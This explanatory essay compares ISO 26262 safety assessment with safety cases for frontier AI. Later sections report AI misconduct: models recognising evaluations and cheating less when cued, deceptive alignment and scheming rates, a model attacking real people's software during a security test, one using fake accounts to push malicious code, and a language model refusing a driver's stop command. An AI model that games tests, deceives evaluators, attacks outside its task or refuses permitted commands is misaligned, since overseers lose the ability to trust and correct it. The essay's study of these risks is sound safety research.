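In-house assessors are the most obvious weakness. The I3 rule makes them independent of the department whose work they check, but the head of steering and the head of safety may still report to the same chief executive, who wants the car released on schedule. In *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics*, Schwierz and Forsberg (2017) compared ISO 26262 with DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware. They left out DO-254's process for dealing with the certification authority because ISO 26262 has no equivalent, and no government authority is responsible for whether companies follow ISO 26262. A company can hire an accredited body such as TÜV SÜD to check its work, but ISO 26262 does not describe how the two should deal with each other.

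Hiring an outside assessor doesn't guarantee a careful check, since the company usually chooses and pays the assessor. QinetiQ, a separate company, was the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, but Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that it approved the manufacturer's work without reading the manufacturer's reports. An in-house assessor who read everything would have been more useful, though an outsider who does so is probably better still.

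Checkers can also end up just ticking boxes. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from the engineering firm, reports that "tick box" mentalities persist after nearly 20 years of industry experience with the standard. According to the slides, ISO 26262 specifies what to do but not necessarily how, so a checklist can't replace thought. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how common the problem is.

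The second edition was meant to discourage this. ISO (2018) lists "objective oriented confirmation measures" among its main changes, and clause 6.4.11.3 allows an auditor to judge whether a process achieved its objectives. If a programmer spends ten minutes reviewing 5,000 lines of steering code and signs the form, the review would satisfy a checklist but not its objective of finding mistakes, because nobody can find many at that speed. Judging by objectives also helps a team that reaches the same result by an unusual route. In aviation, Schwierz and Forsberg cite a finding that chip makers may verify their products more thoroughly than DO-254 requires and still get no credit, because they did not follow DO-254. The drawback of this flexibility is that more depends on the auditor's competence.

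A late assessment puts pressure on the assessor to accept the existing design, because the supplier has already bought its factory tools and a redesign could delay the whole car. Progressive assessment under clause 6.4.12.3 should reveal problems earlier. It also avoids having to reconstruct the evidence afterwards. Schwierz and Forsberg describe how aviation engineers spent years trying to recreate the documents DO-254 requires for microprocessors already on the market, before concluding that this was impractical. But an assessor who spends two years with a project gets to know the team, and may suggest fixes and then find it awkward to reject a design that includes them.

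Each company in a supply chain may have its own assessor, and possibly none of them sees all the evidence. A chip maker's assessor can judge a general-purpose chip only against assumed requirements. The steering supplier's assessor may see only a summary of the chip maker's evidence, and the carmaker's assessor may see only a summary of that. Part 8 requires customer and supplier to agree in writing who does which safety activities and what documents they exchange. This helps if the agreement gives the carmaker's assessor access to the supplier's analyses, not just a certificate. According to Schwierz and Forsberg, chip makers typically don't share detailed design data with aircraft manufacturers. Carmakers may have trouble getting it too.

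Changes made after a review are easy to miss because they often seem unrelated to safety. Suppose test drivers complain that the steering motor cuts out on cobbled streets. A programmer changes the software to shut the motor down only after a torque mismatch has lasted 60 milliseconds instead of 40. The complaints stop, but the software no longer meets its 50-millisecond limit. The test report and signed reviews in the safety case still describe the old software.

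Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets rules for managing changes. The team has to analyse a change's effect on safety before making it and, if there is an effect, update the relevant reviews and the assessment before release. Because the release document names an exact version, anyone can compare it with the version in the test reports. The main weakness is that the team that wants to make a change also decides whether it affects safety. The I3 review of the impact analysis doesn't help much, because that analysis covers the item as a whole and not every edit to the code. A sensible assessor would ask for a list of everything that changed since the last test and examine some of the entries, including ones marked as harmless.

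The third edition of ISO 26262 may change some of these requirements. The scope of ISO's draft of Part 8 still includes supplier interfaces and change management. The confirmation measures are in Part 2, and DIN's project entry for that part describes no changes. Until ISO publishes the new edition, companies have to use the 2018 independence levels and assessment rules.

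## How the method is applied to AI systems

A car's camera system for finding stop signs is usually a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on thousands of labelled pictures rather than from code written line by line. Engineers have adapted ISO 26262 for components like this. Proposals for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available, borrow from the standard much more loosely.

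### Learned components in cars

Under ISO 26262, engineers specify what a component should do and then check each design step against the specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, pointed out that a training set can't replace a specification, because it is only a sample of what the car will encounter. A complete specification may not exist for some tasks, such as recognizing pedestrians, because nobody can write rules that pick out every pedestrian and nothing else.

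Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 34 techniques that the first edition listed for single software units. About 40% of these, including the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, did not apply to a trained model at all. Others still worked, such as fault injection, which an engineer can do in a neural network by breaking its connections.

A trained model also makes mistakes when nothing is broken, so much of its risk falls under ISO 21448, the standard for inadequate design. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software misjudges the road, the feature can switch on where the driver still needs to steer. The paper rates this event S2 for severity and C2 for controllability,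 but QM overall, so ISO 26262 would set no safety requirements for it. A QM result with those two ratings requires an exposure rating of E1 or E2. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability called for a further assessment of the remaining risk.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions in AI systems and ISO 21448 for poor performance. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. It instead helps each project build its own assurance argument, which is in effect the part of the safety case that deals with the AI. Clause 8 covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the result. Clause 14.5 covers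 re-evaluating the argument periodically once the cars are on the road.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a stop-sign detector:

1. An analysis of the whole vehicle sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. From this, engineers derive requirements for the detector. It must find a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.
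3. They translate these into a score that machine-learning engineers can measure, and require the detector to reach it in specified levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
4. They set requirements for the training pictures, which must represent the car's camera, show British signs and include every workable combination of those conditions.
5. People who had no part in the development assemble a separate set of pictures and test the finished model on it.

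The assurance argument has to explain why each step is enough to support the one before it, as in the steering example. Step 2 shows how hard that can be. A detector could meet the 95% requirement and still miss some signs in every frame, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. The chance of missing a sign ten times in a row would be about one in ten trillion only if misses in different frames were independent. A reviewer might also question the training pictures, which come from Germany. The team removed the signs that Britain doesn't use, but the pictures still show German roads, where traffic keeps to the right.

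*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already broken down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards don't achieve this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Data from the road may not solve the problem either. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which count failures without identifying their type can lead even a cautious assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

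One way to reduce the safety requirements on an AI model is to have a simpler program monitor it and block unsafe outputs. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) examined how an independent assessor could judge an AI model that estimates a battery's charge. An ordinary program monitors voltage and temperature, and blocks the estimate if using it could lead to overheating. The assessor can judge the monitor under ISO 26262 and the model under ISO/PAS 8800, and also ask whether the training data were representative and still are. The monitor relieves the model of safety requirements only if it can catch every dangerous failure.

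Large language models are harder to fit into the method, because a carmaker buys them ready-made and has little control over their training. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, gave 30 spoken driving commands to each of four language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Some took many seconds to respond, and one refused an instruction to stop. Delay is a familiar engineering problem, but refusal concerns "value alignment", which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour in line with human values and intent and covers in only a few short sections.

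### Safety cases for frontier AI

ISO/PAS 8800 covers only AI in vehicles, but ISO allows its use as a reference in fields that have no guidance of their own. Frontier AI is such a field. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that ISO 26262 specifies how much rigour a carmaker must apply to a given risk, while AI developers have to decide that for themselves.

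Two papers from 2024 started most of the current work. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that a developer might make:

- **Inability:** the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control:** the safeguards around the model would prevent one.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model would behave well even if it could cause one.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

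Barrett and colleagues expect developers to need the later arguments as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, describes what a safety case should contain and how developers could start writing one. Both papers draw on safety cases in general, not on ISO 26262. Clymer and colleagues cite the use of safety cases in six British industries, and Buhl and colleagues use a definition from the UK defence ministry.

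In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from aviation and nuclear engineering and offer reusable templates for AI safety cases. They argue that traditional safety cases rely on a fixed design and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Their templates combine types of claim, argument and evidence for recurring problems. If a task has no agreed right answers, for instance, the developer might argue that the AI is no worse than the people or system it replaces. They try the approach on an AI system that evaluates government tenders. They also point out that a supplier may update a model without telling the company that uses it. That company then can't tie each release to an exact version, as ISO 26262 does.

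Templates should make safety cases easier to compare. But they also make it easier to fill in a standard outline without thinking through the safety argument, which was already a problem in the car industry.

### A safety case in GSN

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) refer to ISO 26262 as a source of integrity levels and as an example of the rules that frontier AI lacks. Their own safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation and a general ISO/IEC guide to risk. The top goal of that safety case is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. This is a stronger claim than the steering tree's, which was only that the risk is reasonable, and it is hard to reconcile with their view that some risk always remains.

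They support the goal by examining two hazardous events. In the first, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing aims its developers would reject. For each event, they argue separately over controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. Their evidence includes research on filtering dangerous material out of training data, classifiers that block harmful requests, an automated auditing tool, and monitoring for deceptive alignment.

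The controls meant to keep an AI model from helping someone make weapons build on each other. A model can help because its training data contain relevant science, and the data are too vast for a developer to remove all of it. Further training on human ratings of the model's answers discourages harmful answers but does not prevent all of them. The developer could then add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Someone must take responsibility for the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it, much like the person who signs the release of a car.

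The example shows how such a case might be structured, but it isn't a safety case for any particular model. Its evidence comes from studies of various models, and a developer would need results for the version it intends to release.

### When the model recognises the test

The deceptive alignment branch is the harder one to support. As evidence that developers can reduce the risk, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer who relied on such a result would need at least the following elements:

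- Goal: Training has made deceptive behaviour rare in this model.
    - Assumption: The model behaves in use as it does in tests.
    - Solution: Test results from before and after the training

The assumption that a steering motor behaves the same way in a test as on the road is so obvious that nobody would write it down. Carmakers do know of an exception, which is that Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. The test results were accurate, but regulators learned very little from them about the cars on the road. An AI model can come to recognise a test without anyone programming it to.

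The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show that the model believed this, or that it would have behaved worse otherwise. But it does mean that a safety case needs separate evidence for the assumption that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

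Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no deception. If the tests are representative of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. Now suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and the developer can't rule out that this improved its behaviour. The other 40 results support only a rate below about 7% at the same confidence. Even that limit may be too low, because the model could have had suspicions it didn't express, and the 40 tests that raised none may have given it the least reason to deceive.

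There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

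In the post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, by adding one line to a task to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, though, a test that the model recognises as a test could understate cheating almost fivefold.

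Bad results remain informative even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model's reasoning about simulations.

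Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Developers who rely on the improvement in a safety case would first have to establish which explanation is right. They could start by running paired tests like peralice's on many tasks and with subtler cues.

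### Lifecycle evidence and risk reports

Feakins and colleagues have a broader complaint that most safety cases for frontier AI rest on deployment tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because the test aircraft didn't crash. They want a safety case to start with the first design choices, such as what to leave out of the training data, and to continue until the developer retires the model.

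Test recognition strengthens this complaint, because a developer's records of how it trained a model don't depend on how the model behaves under observation. The AISI incident also strengthens it, because the attack happened during a test, and an argument that covers only customers' use would miss it.

Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, though they noted that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing to train. A stronger defence of this limit follows from Lee and colleagues' point that developers discover a model's capabilities after training. AI developers know much less about which training choices produce a trustworthy model than aircraft engineers know about how a design choice affects a wing. For now, a complete record of training choices may therefore do little to show that a model is trustworthy, but it would still help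 investigators after a failure.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how people think about the evidence, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence about the risk. The argument resembles Haddon-Cave's warning after the Nimrod accident that people who start from the conclusion tend to confirm it.

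Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies only to bad ones. They add that the UK defence ministry considered Haddon-Cave's "risk cases" and rejected them. The answer is only partly convincing, because a developer with a launch date has the same incentive as the Nimrod's manufacturers to write a bad safety case. A risk report has a practical advantage, since its author can conclude that the risk is high and still have written a good report. But it also needs an argument, because readers have to see why the evidence supports its estimate and not a higher one.

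### What would replace exposure and controllability

Some developers already sort models into levels. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and both call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Feakins and colleagues see these levels as a possible counterpart to ASILs and suggest developing industry standards for them, although they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels.

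The parallel is incomplete because a capability level mainly reflects how much harm a model could do, which is closest to severity. Feakins and colleagues do not propose replacements for exposure and controllability, but the table includes some possible ones.

| Scale | In the steering system | Possible counterpart for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Injuries if the motor turns the wheel | Deaths or damage if the model acts badly or someone misuses it |
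| Exposure | How often people drive on motorways | How often the model works where a bad action could do lasting harm |
| Controllability | Whether the driver can hold the car | Whether people or monitoring software can stop the harm in time |

The severity scale would need more classes. Its top class, S3, already covers a single death, and Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so every such catastrophe would get the same rating.

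Exposure works reasonably well for accidents. A model that only summarises documents is rarely in a position to do lasting damage, but one that runs a company's servers always is. This is a reason to rate each use separately, as ISO 26262 rates hazardous events, instead of giving the model a single level. Rarity shouldn't lower the rating for deliberate misuse, however. If one user in ten million wants to build a weapon, a service with 500 million users has 50 of them, and they will look for the rare situation in which the safeguards fail.

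Controllability may be the most useful addition, because it would make developers state who is supposed to stop the harm and how quickly. It is also likely to change with each new model. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A more capable model's potential harms could therefore be rated both more severe and harder to control, even if its developer changed nothing about how people use it.

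ISO also fixes the table that converts these ratings into an ASIL, so a carmaker can argue about the ratings but can't change which ASIL they produce. AI developers write their own levels and can revise them.

### Outside checkers

Independent checking of AI developers is growing quickly. The comparison with ISO 26262 that follows is the author's own.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask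 for delays.

These evaluators work for other organisations, so their management is more independent of the developer than ISO 26262 requires even at I3, its strictest level. Their resources are less clearly independent, because the evaluators rely on the developer for access to the models and the people who built them. ISO 26262 has no equivalent of the evaluators' right to publish, and the public may never see an assessor's report.

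A functional safety assessor has to give a verdict, and a rejection sends the company back to fix the problem. METR's staff have access and a right to publish, but if they published a damning report on a model, Anthropic could still release the model without breaking a rule comparable to the one in ISO 26262. Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners are backed by a regulator.

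Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first law in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers won't be able to opt out, which makes the requirement firmer than a voluntary agreement or ISO 26262 itself. But the audits won't be tied to releases, as a functional safety assessment is, which has to finish before each one. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had reached version 5.2. At that pace, several models would come into use between audits.
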